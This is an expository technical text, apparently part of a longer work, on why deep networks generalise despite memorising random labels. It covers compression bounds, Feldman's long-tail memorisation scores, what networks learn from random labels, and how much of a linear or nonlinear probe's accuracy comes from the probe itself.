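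Wilson points out that newer bounds for language models with billions of weights no longer depend on compressing the model into a small subspace. Some of these bounds tighten as the models grow, because larger models can take up less memory after compression than smaller ones. Why larger models compress better is an open question. Wilson suggests that adding weights greatly increases the volume of flat solutions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, so training finds them more easily.

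The compressed network plays the same role as the surrogate in Negrea and colleagues' defence of uniform convergence, so this approach works best when compression keeps most of the network's accuracy.

### When memorisation does no harm

Compression removes memorised exceptions, but a network may also generalise well while keeping them. Statisticians use the terms benign overfitting and *benign interpolation* for a model that fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts well. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes an explanation by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), who split the learned function into a simple part that makes the useful predictions and a spiky part that corrects those predictions at the training points so that the fit is perfect.

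Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier works this way. Its signal weights are the simple part, and its noise weights are the spiky part. The spikes are harmless because its inputs have so many dimensions.

With few dimensions, the spikes can seriously harm generalisation. In the one-dimensional construction from Zhang and colleagues' proof, a new input between the training points could easily fall where the output swings widely.

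The CIFAR-10 networks also had a higher test error when more of their training labels were random. Part of the increase must come from having fewer true labels to learn from, so the experiment doesn't show how much the memorised noise alone raised the error.

Model size can also affect generalisation. Belkin and colleagues (2019) described a pattern called *double descent*, in which test error first falls as a model grows, then rises as it becomes just large enough to fit the training set, and then falls again. Wilson traces the first reports of it to at least 1989.

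A preference for small norms helps explain the second fall. When a linear model has exactly as many weights as training examples, there is usually only one perfect fit, even if it is spiky. Adding weights allows many perfect fits, including all the earlier ones, so the smallest norm among them can only stay the same or fall. A larger model can memorise more, but it also has a better range of solutions for training to find.

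Benign interpolation also shows that a large generalisation gap doesn't always mean a model has learned badly. Suppose a fifth of the labels are wrong in both the training and the test set, and nobody can predict which. A model that fits every training label has a gap of at least 20 percentage points, no matter how much data it has, because even the best possible classifier would disagree with a fifth of the test labels. So a bound on the gap that shrinks to zero as the dataset grows can't hold for such a model.

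### When memorisation helps

Vitaly Feldman goes further in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), arguing that a classifier may have to memorise to reach the best possible accuracy. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as dogs of a certain breed photographed from a certain angle. A few subpopulations are common, but a *long tail* of others are rare, so many appear only once in the training set.

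When an image is unlike all the others, the training algorithm can't tell whether it is a mistake or the only example of a rare subpopulation. If it is a mistake, memorising its label usually costs little. If it belongs to a rare subpopulation, the memorised label will help to classify similar images later. In Feldman's model, the accuracy lost by ignoring such images is

extra test error = number of lone examples that the classifier gets wrong × τ

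where τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once in the training set. For a long-tailed distribution, τ is around 1/*n*. Suppose that 5,000 of 50,000 training images are the only members of their subpopulations. A classifier that gets all of them wrong then loses about 5,000 ÷ 50,000, or 10 percentage points. If nearly all subpopulations were either common or extremely rare, τ would be much smaller and there would be little to gain from memorising.

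The argument also requires that the label of a lone example can't be inferred from the other subpopulations, which is why fitting that example counts as memorisation. With random labels this is true of every image, but memorising them doesn't help the network generalise, because one image's label doesn't help predict the labels of even very similar images.

Feldman also defined a *memorisation score* for each training example *i*:

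mem(*i*) = P(the network gives *i* its label when *i* is in the training set) − P(the same when *i* is left out)

The probabilities are taken over the randomness in training, such as the starting weights. An ordinary photograph of a dog scores close to 0, because the network would classify it correctly even without training on it. For Inception V3 on random ImageNet labels, the first probability averages 0.952 and the second is 0.001, so the average score is about 0.95.

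Computing the scores exactly would mean retraining the network without each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images in turn. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang instead estimated the scores by training 2,000 ResNet-50 networks, each on a random 70% of the training set. About 1,400 networks trained on any given image and about 600 did not, so they estimated the image's score by comparing how often the two groups labelled it correctly. With groups of this size, the standard error of a score is at most about 0.024.

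Roughly a third of the ImageNet training images had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more, so training on the true labels also led to a lot of memorisation, though far less than random labels would. When Feldman and Zhang removed the high-scoring images and retrained, test accuracy fell by more than when they removed the same number at random, as the long-tail theory predicts. If the memorised images had mostly been mislabelled, removing them should have raised test accuracy.

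They also measured how much each training image affected the network's accuracy on each test image. In the pairs with the strongest effects, the two images usually looked very similar, and most of the affected test images depended on a single training image. This supports the idea that memorising one example can be enough for a network to classify images from a rare subpopulation. However, some of the pairs were near-duplicates, which ImageNet contains because people collected its training and test images in the same way, so a network in ordinary use might gain less from memorising.

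The scores may also overstate how much a network memorises when it has the full dataset. If a subpopulation has two or three members, a random 70% of the images will often include only one of them, which then looks like a lone example. Removing high-scoring images is also an imperfect test because it removes difficult but learnable images along with memorised ones. Experiments that suppress memorisation during training test the theory more directly.

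### Is any of this peculiar to deep networks?

Wilson argues that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". In his view, a model can fit noise and still generalise if it is flexible enough to fit anything and prefers simple functions among those that fit. He calls this preference a *soft inductive bias* because it discourages complicated functions without ruling them out.

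His simplest example is a polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty that gets stronger for higher powers:

loss = misfit to the data + sum over *j* of 2^*j* × (coefficient of *x*^*j*)²

If the data lie on a straight line, the polynomial fits them with just its constant and linear terms, because using higher powers would raise the penalty without improving the fit. It uses the higher powers when the data are pure noise, and fits those too. A plot shows reasonable curves for two structured functions and a perfect fit to random numbers.

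The second example is closer to the original experiment. A Gaussian process, a model related to kernel methods, defines a probability distribution over functions and updates it with the training data. Wilson shows results for one trained on CIFAR-10 with increasing numbers of altered labels. It fits all the training labels, and its test accuracy falls steadily as more of them are altered, as it did for Zhang and colleagues' networks.

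Wilson also measured the marginal likelihood, which is the probability, before the model has seen any data, that it would produce the training labels. It fell as more labels were altered, both for the Gaussian process and for a ResNet. PAC-Bayes bounds are directly related to the marginal likelihood, so they differ between true and random labels even though the model can fit both.

These examples show that other models besides deep networks can both fit noise and generalise. Zhang and colleagues would probably agree, since they reported the kernel results themselves and wrote that generalisation isn't necessarily easy to understand in linear models either. Their disagreement with Wilson is about theory. They wrote that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure by which these enormous models are simple, and Wilson answers that description length is one.

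The polynomial is also easier to explain than a network trained without regularisation, because its preference for low powers is explicit in the loss. Wilson acknowledges this difference and says researchers are only beginning to understand what shapes the implicit preferences of networks.

Sterkenburg and colleagues think that this leaves a gap. In classical theory, a model provably generalises if it comes from a small enough class, whether or not the functions in the class are simple. A class of ten complicated functions therefore has a strong guarantee, while the functions sin(α*x*), which look simple and have a single adjustable number, form a class with infinite VC dimension. The newer explanations call individual functions simple because they have a small norm or a short description. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, no comparable theorem shows that such functions generalise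 better, so calling them simple presents an assumption about the data as an established principle.

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the bound on description length, which may seem to be such a theorem, is useful only if the networks that fit the data happen to have short descriptions in the code we chose beforehand. The theorem doesn't specify when they will. They also point out that a different code can make a short description long, just as different features changed the norm in the MNIST experiment.

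Wilson replies to the last point that switching to another programming language adds at most the length of a program that translates between the two. That length is typically measured in kilobytes, which he considers negligible next to the size of modern datasets. He is right about ImageNet, where adding 5 kilobytes to the 46.3 would raise the complexity term in the simple bound from 32 to 33 percentage points. But for MNIST, the same 5 kilobytes would raise it from 13 to 50 points, so the choice of language can determine whether a bound on a small dataset is useful.

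The two sides disagree more about what remains to be explained than about the mathematics. Once we have a short description of a trained network, the bound applies without any further assumption about simplicity. But the bound doesn't explain why training on photographs leads to networks with short descriptions. Wilson cites Goldblum and colleagues (2024), who found that both neural networks and real-world data tend towards short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues would count this as an assumption about the world that needs its own evidence.

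Researchers may have to gather such evidence separately for each kind of data. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss Batterman and Woodward (2025), who argue that natural images share statistical regularities, including power-law correlations, that deep networks are well suited to finding. Teney and colleagues (2025) report that the usual preference for simple functions is close to ideal for classifying images but works less well on tabular data. So a preference that helps a network generalise on photographs can hurt it on other data, even if its capacity to memorise is the same.

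## What does a network learn when its labels are random?

A network trained on random labels memorises them, but it also learns some of the structure of the images. Its first layer adapts to common patterns in small patches of the images, which can speed up later training on other labels. Most of the memorisation happens in the last layers. Networks that start from different weights and memorise the same labels make different predictions on new images. If training includes data augmentation, a probe can predict the true CIFAR-10 classes from the network's representations with 76% accuracy.

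### Why networks fit patterns before noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared how networks fit real data and noise. They trained perceptrons on MNIST and small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. For the noise, they replaced either the labels with random ones or the images with Gaussian noise.

One experiment measured how often a perceptron misclassified each of 1,000 examples after a single epoch of training, across 100 random starts. If all examples were equally hard, the counts would differ only by chance. With a 10% chance of a correct answer, nearly every example would be classified correctly between 4 and 16 times out of 100. The counts for noise images matched what chance would produce. With real digits, many examples were almost always right or almost always wrong, because some digits fit the patterns that the perceptron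 learns first and others don't.

The examples differed much less with random labels than on real data, but still by more than chance would explain. Some must have been easier to learn than others, perhaps because similar digits happened to receive the same label.

They also measured how much the loss later in training depended on each training image:

sensitivity to *x* = average over steps *t* of |∂*L*ₜ/∂*x*|

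Here *L*ₜ is the average loss after *t* steps, and the derivative measures how much that loss would have changed if the pixels of *x* had been slightly different. Only some of the images had a high sensitivity on 1,000 real digits, compared with nearly all of them on random data. This makes sense because a network can learn a rule without depending much on any single example, but it needs the image itself to memorise that image's label. The network in this test had only two layers of 16 units.

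A third measure was the share of held-out images close to a boundary between two predicted classes. Arpit and colleagues counted an image if changing each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 255, could change the network's prediction. The share rose during training and was higher for networks trained on random labels or noise images than for those trained on real data. Memorising therefore seems to require more complicated boundaries.

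In experiments on datasets with 20% to 80% random labels, the network learned the general pattern before the exceptions. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as it memorised the random labels. The share of images near a decision boundary rose steeply during the same period.

*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* offers an explanation for this order. In its main experiment, VGG-16 learned CIFAR-100 with half of the labels randomly permuted. Before the network fitted the wrong labels, it classified many mislabelled images as their true class.

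The explanation starts from the gradient for a weight in the last layer that connects a feature to a class. The part that depends on the labels is, apart from its sign, the average over all images of

(1 if the image has this label, otherwise 0) × (the feature's activation − its average activation)

CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so about 250 keep their true label. If these images tend to activate the feature, their terms in the gradient have the same sign and add up to about 250 times the size of one term. Another 250 or so images carry the same label by chance. Their terms have random signs and mostly cancel, typically leaving a sum about 16 times the size of one term. The rest of the gradient doesn't depend on the labels and is close to zero at the start, because the network gives every class about the same probability. The first steps therefore follow the correct labels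 almost entirely.

The derivation assumes ordinary gradient descent over the whole dataset and holds only near the starting weights, but gradients measured during training agreed with it. It may also explain why the loss took longer to start falling in the original experiments with fully random labels. If every label is random, nearly all the terms cancel at first, so the gradient is weak.

Regularisation can slow the memorisation of random labels. Arpit and colleagues trained networks with several regularisers at different strengths, and compared training accuracy on random labels with validation accuracy on true ones. Dropout greatly reduced memorisation and left accuracy on real data almost unchanged. It worked best of the regularisers tested, especially when combined with adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. This qualifies the earlier finding that Inception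 V3 could fit 91% of random ImageNet labels with weight decay and dropout, since that run used only one strength of each.

### What the first layer learns

Arpit and colleagues noticed that even a network trained on random CIFAR-10 labels had first-layer filters that looked structured. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) explained where at least part of this structure comes from.

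The result is about the *principal components* of the data, which are perpendicular directions along which the inputs' coordinates are uncorrelated. In patches of 5 by 5 pixels from CIFAR-10, the first component has a variance of 12.3 and the second only 1.45. The first is roughly the overall brightness of the patch, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

Maennel and colleagues prove that the weights of the first layer come to have the same principal components as the data. The proof uses a symmetry. In the usual case, where every component has a different variance, it goes as follows:

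1. Assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and describe each input by its coordinates along the principal components. If we reverse the sign of the first coordinate in every input, the distribution of the data stays the same.
2. The starting weights have no preferred direction. If we reverse the first coordinate of every weight vector in the first layer, their distribution stays the same too.
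3. The first layer uses an input *x* only through the products *w*·*x*. If we reverse the coordinate in both *w* and *x*, the two changes cancel. The later layers then receive the same values, the loss is the same, and each training step changes the weights in the same way except for the reversed sign.
4. Random labels don't depend on the inputs, so the reversed dataset is exactly as likely as the original with the same labels. A trained weight vector (*w*₁, *w*₂, …) is therefore exactly as likely as (−*w*₁, *w*₂, …).
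5. The average of *w*₁*w*₂ must then equal the average of −*w*₁*w*₂, so it is zero. The same holds for every pair of coordinates. The weights are uncorrelated along the principal components of the data, which makes these the principal components of the weights as well.

The fourth step would fail with true labels. If airplane images tended to be brighter, for example, reversing the brightness would produce a dataset that doesn't occur.

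The alignment is trivial before training, because weights that vary equally in all directions have no principal components of their own. Training makes the weights vary more along some of the data's components than others. The theorem doesn't specify how much more, but in the experiments the weights' variation along a component usually increased with the data's variation up to a point and then decreased. Maennel and colleagues suggest, without proof, that components with a larger variance produce larger gradients, and that training limits the weights' variation along the very largest components so that these don't dominate the rest.

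The alignment also appeared in networks trained on real photographs, even though these don't follow a Gaussian distribution and the patches that a convolution processes overlap, which the theorem doesn't allow for. In 70 wide residual networks trained on random CIFAR-10 labels, the main principal components of the 4,480 first-layer filters clearly resembled those of the image patches, although the resemblance wasn't noticeable in individual filters. The theorem describes an average over many runs, so the match for a single network is only approximate.

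The alignment also appeared with true labels, presumably because a 3-by-3-pixel patch contains little information about the class. The first layer therefore learns something about photographs, but the theorem gives no reason to think it learns anything about dogs or airplanes.

### Does this help with later training?

Maennel and colleagues trained networks on images with random labels, then replaced the last layer with a new one and trained the networks on different images from the same dataset. Before the second stage, they scaled each layer's weights back to their original size, because larger weights change the effective size of each training step. Without this rescaling, any gain could have come from the size of the weights alone.

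In one experiment, a VGG-16 network trained on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images randomly assigned to five classes, then on 25,000 other images. It learned the second set faster than a network that started from scratch, whether the second set had true labels or new random ones, but its final test accuracy on true labels was lower.

Two further experiments support the explanation based on the first layer. In one, a simple network received random filters drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the filters trained on random labels. It learned about as fast as a network that received the trained filters. The covariance must have been the useful part, since the random filters had nothing else in common with the trained ones.

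The second experiment left out random labels altogether. The group calculated suitable starting weights from the principal components of the images, and repeated this for deeper layers using the outputs of the layers before. They then trained a network with three convolutional layers on true CIFAR-10 labels:

| Layers with calculated starting weights | Training accuracy after 100 steps | Training accuracy after 1,000 steps | Test accuracy after 1,000 steps |
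|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 58% | 53% |
| First | 34% | 61% | 55% |
| First two | 38% | 67% | 56% |
| All three | 41% | 68% | 56% |

Doing this for all three layers worked as well as copying them from a network trained on random labels. The statistics of the images therefore account for the whole benefit of memorising in this small network.

The ImageNet results are less clear. ResNet-18 gained from training on random ImageNet labels in every comparison, but its gains may come partly from larger weights. It was the only architecture whose weights the group did not scale back, because they saw no obvious way to do so without changing its predictions. In the experiments with the fewest images, no other architecture gained. With 500,000 images in each stage, training on random labels first sometimes sped up VGG-16's later training and sometimes slowed it down.

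Pretraining on random labels could also slow VGG-16's later training on CIFAR-10, for example with 50 random classes and larger starting weights. Maennel and colleagues trace this to the late layers, where many units became so specialised during pretraining that few new images activated them. When training on the new task began, activity in these layers fell abruptly, in some cases permanently. A ReLU that outputs zero for every image has a gradient of zero, so it can't recover by itself. This left the network with less usable capacity for the new task. Widening the layers reduced the problem, which fits this explanation.

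How a network trains on random labels may indicate how well its architecture suits the images. In *Neural Architecture Search with Random Labels*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2021) used random CIFAR-10 labels to choose the architecture whose weights turned furthest from their starting direction. Its test accuracy on the true labels was 93.45%, compared with 93.76% for one chosen the same way with true labels.

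### Do networks memorise the same labels in the same way?

Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same random labels and different starting weights, and compared their predictions. Each prediction is a probability for every class, and the measure of disagreement was

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

If one network assigns a probability of 1 to dog for an image and another assigns a probability of 1 to cat, each prediction has an entropy of zero. Their average assigns one half to each class and has an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is 1 bit. If both networks assign one half to each class, the disagreement is zero.

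The networks' predictions on the training images differed for a while, then became almost identical, as fitting the labels required. On the test images, each network became more confident, but their predictions increasingly differed. In further runs, a test image was equally likely to receive any of the ten labels, depending on the network's starting weights. The predictions of networks trained on true labels differed little on either set.

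Gu and Tresp (2019) had earlier come to a similar conclusion in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*. They compared what different networks had learned and memorised, and summed up the result as "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize".

These results count against the simplest picture of a memorising network, in which it works like a lookup table and gives a new image the label of the most similar training image. If the networks worked this way and all measured similarity in the same way, they would agree on every test image, and they don't. The experiment doesn't exclude the possibility that each network has its own measure of similarity, which depends on its starting weights.

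Training times are further evidence against the idea that the networks work like lookup tables, because Attri and Guth's networks needed fewer passes per image as the training set grew. The same happened with random pixels, so this can't depend on edges or textures that the images share. Larger sets required wider networks, but that fits either view, because a lookup table also needs more space for more entries.

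We don't know how general the drop in passes per image is. Arpit and colleagues found the opposite on MNIST, where perceptrons took more epochs to fit larger training sets. The increase was much steeper when the data contained noise images. The perceptrons had at least three million weights for no more than 60,000 images, so they were probably not running out of capacity. The two experiments used different architectures, images and optimiser settings, and we don't know which of these differences matters.

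Attri and Guth's suggestion that networks may not use any inductive bias when they memorise arbitrary labels seems too strong given the alignment result. They compared only the final predictions, and two networks can learn the same statistics of image patches in their first layers and still label new images differently. Their plots also show that networks trained on random labels agree slightly more on real test images than independent guessers would, while networks trained on random pixels do not.

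### What does a probe find in these networks?

*The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* tested whether a probe can recover the true classes from a network trained only on random labels. The network was an encoder, usually a ResNet-18 without its last layer, followed by a small perceptron that turned the encoder's output into class scores. After training, the researchers froze the encoder and fitted two kinds of probe to its output, a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour probe. The nearest-neighbour probe finds the 20 training images whose representations are closest to that of a test image and returns their most common true class.

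Both probes used the true labels, although the network never had. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10's test images, where guessing would give 10%:

| Labels used to train the network | Augmentation | Nearest-neighbour probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting weights) | – | 40.6% | 43.8% |
| Random | No | 12.4% | 29.8% |
| Random | Yes | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| True | No | 83.6% | 83.9% |
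| True | Yes | 91.3% | 92.5% |

The first row shows that a probe can do far better than chance on an untrained network. Convolutions with random weights keep much of the information in an image, and some of that information is related to the class.

Without augmentation, training on random labels sharply reduced the nearest-neighbour probe's accuracy, mainly in the later layers. At the output of the first of ResNet-18's four stages, accuracy fell only slightly, from 36.9% before training to 34.3% after. At the output of the fourth stage, it fell from 36.2% to 14.9%.

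A linear probe on the same network still reached 29.8%, about three times chance. Memorising had mixed images of different classes together, so an image's nearest neighbours were no longer much use for predicting its class, but a linear classifier could still find directions related to the class. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the linear probe did slightly better on ResNet-18 after training on random labels (4.7%) than before (3.7%).

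The outcome changed when the researchers augmented the images by cropping and mirroring them, altering their colours, and blending pairs of images and their labels. The network still memorised the random label of every original training image, but the nearest-neighbour probe's accuracy reached 76.2%, far above the result for the untrained network. On Tiny ImageNet, augmentation raised the probe's accuracy from 2.4% to 33.4%, compared with 46.6% for true labels with augmentation. Memorising took much longer with augmentation. On CIFAR-10, neither the loss nor the probe's accuracy improved for about 3,000 epochs, and then both improved rapidly.

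### Why does augmentation help?

The researchers' explanation is that augmentation creates more versions of the images than the network can memorise separately. To test this, they made a fixed number of altered versions of each CIFAR-10 image. When every version had its own random label, the labels became harder to fit as the number of versions increased, and eventually the network failed to fit them within 980,000 steps. When all versions of an image shared a label, probe accuracy rose with the number of versions. In this case, the network could save capacity by giving versions of the same image similar representations.

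One test divides the average distance between two versions of the same image by the average distance between different images. At the encoder's output, this ratio was 0.87 for the untrained network and 0.99 after training on random labels without augmentation. Training on random labels with augmentation gave 0.68, almost the same as true labels with augmentation (0.69).

For a squared-error loss, the effect follows from a simple identity. Suppose the network gives the outputs *f*₁, …, *f*_B for *B* versions of an image with label *y*, and their average is *m*. Then

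average of |*f*ᵢ − *y*|² = average of |*f*ᵢ − *m*|² + |*m* − *y*|²

If a network outputs 0.8 and 0.4 for two versions of an image whose label *y* is 1, the average squared error is 0.20. Of this, 0.04 comes from the difference between the two outputs and 0.16 from the error of their average. The first part doesn't depend on the label, so reducing it makes the network treat the versions alike whether *y* is true or random. Methods that learn from images without labels often minimise a similar quantity.

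Giving the same random label to different images of the same class doesn't help. In another test, the researchers replaced the altered versions of each of 1,000 images with 50 different photographs from the same true class, all with the same random label. The nearest-neighbour probe reached only 12.4%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary augmentation of 1,000 images. Images that share a label apparently have to be similar enough for the network to recognise them as the same picture.

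This also shows that the information about classes comes from augmentation, which trains the network to ignore certain differences between pictures. Maennel and colleagues left augmentation out of their experiments for this reason, calling it a weak supervisory signal. Both studies used random labels, but only the networks trained with augmentation received this signal.

### Which layers memorise?

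In the networks trained with augmentation, the nearest-neighbour probe worked well throughout the encoder when fitted with the true labels, but fell to chance in the small perceptron after the encoder. When fitted with the random labels, it was at chance throughout the encoder and began to succeed only in the perceptron.

*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* found a similar division without augmentation, in the VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100 with half the labels permuted. At each layer, the researchers estimated how easily a linear classifier could separate the mislabelled images when they were grouped by training label and when they were grouped by true class. Even after the network had memorised its training set, most layers separated these images by true class about as well as they separated test images. Separation by true class got worse and separation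 by training label improved only in the last few layers.

If the last layers hold most of the memorised labels, undoing their training should restore generalisation. The researchers tested this by resetting a single layer of the fully trained network to its weights from an earlier epoch. Resetting the last convolutional layer restored test accuracy to more than 90% of its peak during training, even though the three layers after it kept their final weights.

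However, half of the labels in this experiment were true, so the early layers could still learn the real classes. When ResNet-18 was trained on fully random labels without augmentation, probes detected no more class information in its early layers than before training. Those layers had kept what the architecture already provided without learning the classes.

### What a successful probe doesn't show

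A probe can recover the true classes even from a network trained on random labels, so its accuracy alone is poor evidence of which labels the network learned. The nearest-neighbour probe reached 76.2% on a network trained on random labels with augmentation, only seven points less than on one trained on true labels without augmentation.

More informative is the comparison with networks that never received the true labels. With augmentation and true labels, training raised the nearest-neighbour probe's accuracy from 40.6% to 91.3%, a gain of about 51 points. With the same kind of augmentation and random labels, the gain was about 36 points. Roughly 70% of the improvement therefore didn't require true labels, and only the remaining 15 points are evidence that the true labels made a difference. (Some of a probe's accuracy can also come from the probe's own capacity to memorise, which this comparison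 doesn't measure.)

A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the classes to make its predictions. A probe could predict the class of most new images from the representations of the network trained on random labels, but the network's own output contained no usable information about the class. The network may have used some of the features that the probe used to distinguish training images, since knowing that a picture shows a dog narrows down which picture it is.

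## How much of a probe's accuracy can come from the probe itself?

All of a probe's training accuracy can come from the probe, because even a linear probe can memorise about as many random two-class labels as the representation has dimensions. Accuracy on held-out examples is much better evidence, since a probe that has only memorised its training examples can't do better than guessing on new ones. But if the test set repeats words or other items from the training set, a probe can score well by remembering their labels. Researchers use control tasks to measure how well it could do this way. Even a probe that passes this check shows only that a property can be predicted from the representation, not that the network computed the property or uses it.

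### How many random labels can a linear probe fit?

A linear probe for two classes takes a weighted sum of the *d* numbers in a representation, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. If we picture each representation as a point, the probe separates the two classes with a flat surface, which is a line when *d* = 2. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of *n* points in general position such a surface can produce.

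We can count the labellings by adding one point at a time. Let *C*(*n*, *m*) be the number of labellings of *n* points that a probe with *m* adjustable numbers can produce. With a bias, *m* = *d* + 1.

1. Take any labelling of *n* points that the probe can produce, and add a new point. The surface puts the new point on one side or the other, so the old labelling extends to at least one labelling of all *n* + 1 points.
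2. If some surface that produces the old labelling passes exactly through the new point, a tiny shift can put the point on either side. The old labelling then extends to two new ones.
3. Forcing the surface through a given point uses up one adjustable number, so this happens for *C*(*n*, *m* − 1) of the old labellings.
4. Therefore *C*(*n* + 1, *m*) = *C*(*n*, *m*) + *C*(*n*, *m* − 1).

Coin tosses follow the same rule, and dividing by the 2ⁿ possible labellings gives

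share of labellings that the probe can fit = P(at most *d* heads in *n* − 1 tosses of a fair coin)

With *n* = *d* + 1 points there are only *d* tosses, so the probability is 1 and the probe can fit every labelling. With *n* = 2(*d* + 1) there are 2*d* + 1 tosses, and by symmetry the probability is one half. For the four corners of a square, the formula gives 7/8, or 14 of the 16 labellings. No line can produce the other two, in which diagonally opposite corners have the same label and neighbouring corners have different ones.

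Many mid-sized language and image models have representations of 768 numbers. A linear probe on such a representation can fit every two-class labelling of 769 examples and half of all labellings of 1,538. The share it can fit falls abruptly around this point, from over 99% at 1,440 examples to under 1% at 1,640. Each random label carries one bit, so the probe's limit is 2 bits per weight, the same as MacKay found for a single-layer network.

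If a perfect fit exists, training a linear probe without a penalty on the weights will eventually find one. Training a deep network can miss it, but the cross-entropy loss of a linear probe has no local minima to get stuck in. A researcher with 1,000 labelled examples and 768 numbers per representation would therefore see 100% training accuracy for practically any property, even a meaningless one.

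### What happens with more training examples?

With more examples, the probe can no longer fit random labels perfectly, but it can still do better than chance on its training set. This effect is easiest to calculate for a least-squares probe, which minimises the squared difference between its score and a label of +1 or −1. We leave out the bias term because it makes almost no difference.

1. The probe's *n* scores are a projection of the *n* labels, *s* = *Hy*. The matrix *H* depends only on the representations.
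2. The score of example *i* is *s*ᵢ = *H*ᵢᵢ*y*ᵢ + (the sum of *H*ᵢⱼ*y*ⱼ over all other examples *j*). The first part pulls the score towards the example's own label. The values *H*ᵢᵢ add up to *d*, so their average is *h* = *d* ÷ *n*.
3. The second part is noise from the other random labels, with an average of zero. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so *H*² = *H*, and the squares of all entries in row *i* add up to *H*ᵢᵢ. The variance of the noise is therefore *H*ᵢᵢ − *H*ᵢᵢ², or about *h*(1 − *h*).
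4. The probe is right when the score has the same sign as the label. If the noise is roughly normal and the values *H*ᵢᵢ are similar, then

training accuracy ≈ Φ(*h* ÷ √(*h*(1 − *h*))) = Φ(√(*h* ÷ (1 − *h*)))

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. For *d* = 768, the formula gives:

| Training examples | Training accuracy on random labels | Held-out accuracy on random labels |
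|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 84% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 66% | 50% |
| 50,000 | 55% | 50% |
| 1,281,167 (all of ImageNet) | 51% | 50% |

For large datasets, the excess over 50% is about 0.4 × √(*d* ÷ *n*), so using a hundred times as many examples cuts it to a tenth. The accuracy also depends on how the probe is trained. By Cover's count, a perfect fit exists for about half of all labellings of 1,536 examples, but the least-squares probe averages only 84% because it minimises squared error rather than the number of mistakes.

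A probe with a hidden layer can memorise far more than one without. By Yun and colleagues' formula, a probe with about 270 hidden units can, given the right weights, fit any two-class labels of 50,000 representations in general position. Training can come close to a perfect fit, as Zhang and colleagues found with a one-hidden-layer perceptron.

With random labels, held-out accuracy stays at chance, as it did in the original random-label test, but it can exceed 50% by luck if the test set is small. With 100 test examples, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a researcher who probed 25 layers and reported only the best would expect about 60%, if the layers' results were independent.

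### When does held-out accuracy mislead?

Held-out accuracy is misleading when the test set repeats items from the training set. Suppose a probe has to predict the part of speech of each word in a sentence. The researcher holds back whole sentences for testing, but most of their words also occur in the training sentences. If the network's representations identify each word, the probe can memorise the word's usual part of speech. This will work on new sentences even if the network has learned nothing about grammar.

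Such a dictionary can get most tags right. Voita and Titov (2020) trained a probe on the word vectors at the input of ELMo, a language model from 2018, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. These vectors don't depend on the rest of the sentence, but the probe still predicted 93.7% of the tags correctly. With the vectors from ELMo's next layer, which do take the sentence into account, it reached 97.5%.

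Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, adapted the random-label test to this problem. They used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with hand-annotated grammar and 45 tags, and built the control task as follows:

1. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one tag at random, in proportion to how often each tag occurs in the real data.
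2. Give this tag to every occurrence of the word, in both the training and the test sentences, whatever the context.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same representations to predict the random tags, and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
4. Calculate

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Zhang and colleagues gave every image its own random label, so nothing the network memorised could help on new images. In the control task, each word has the same random label wherever it occurs, so a probe that has memorised the label of "love" can use it again in a new sentence, just as it could reuse a real tag. The highest possible accuracy in the control task is the share of test words that also occur in the training sentences, plus a little for lucky guesses on the rest.

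These are the results for ELMo's first layer above the word vectors:

| Probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
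| Two hidden layers of 10 units | 97.2% | 81.7% | 15.4 |

The six probes have almost the same accuracy on the real tags, but differ by up to 29 points on the control task. The linear probe has about 46,000 weights, and the probe with one large hidden layer has about 1.07 million. The extra million weights raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the control task, so nearly all the added capacity went into memorising words. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units removed over half of the gain on the control task and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

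Selectivity is more useful for choosing between probes than for working out how much of one probe's accuracy comes from the representation. If two probes have the same accuracy on the real task, the accuracy of the one that memorises less is harder to explain without grammar. But a linear probe that scores 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task didn't necessarily get 71.2 points of its real accuracy from memorisation. The control result shows only how much the probe can memorise when it has no alternative, so on the real task it could have used grammatical information for every word.

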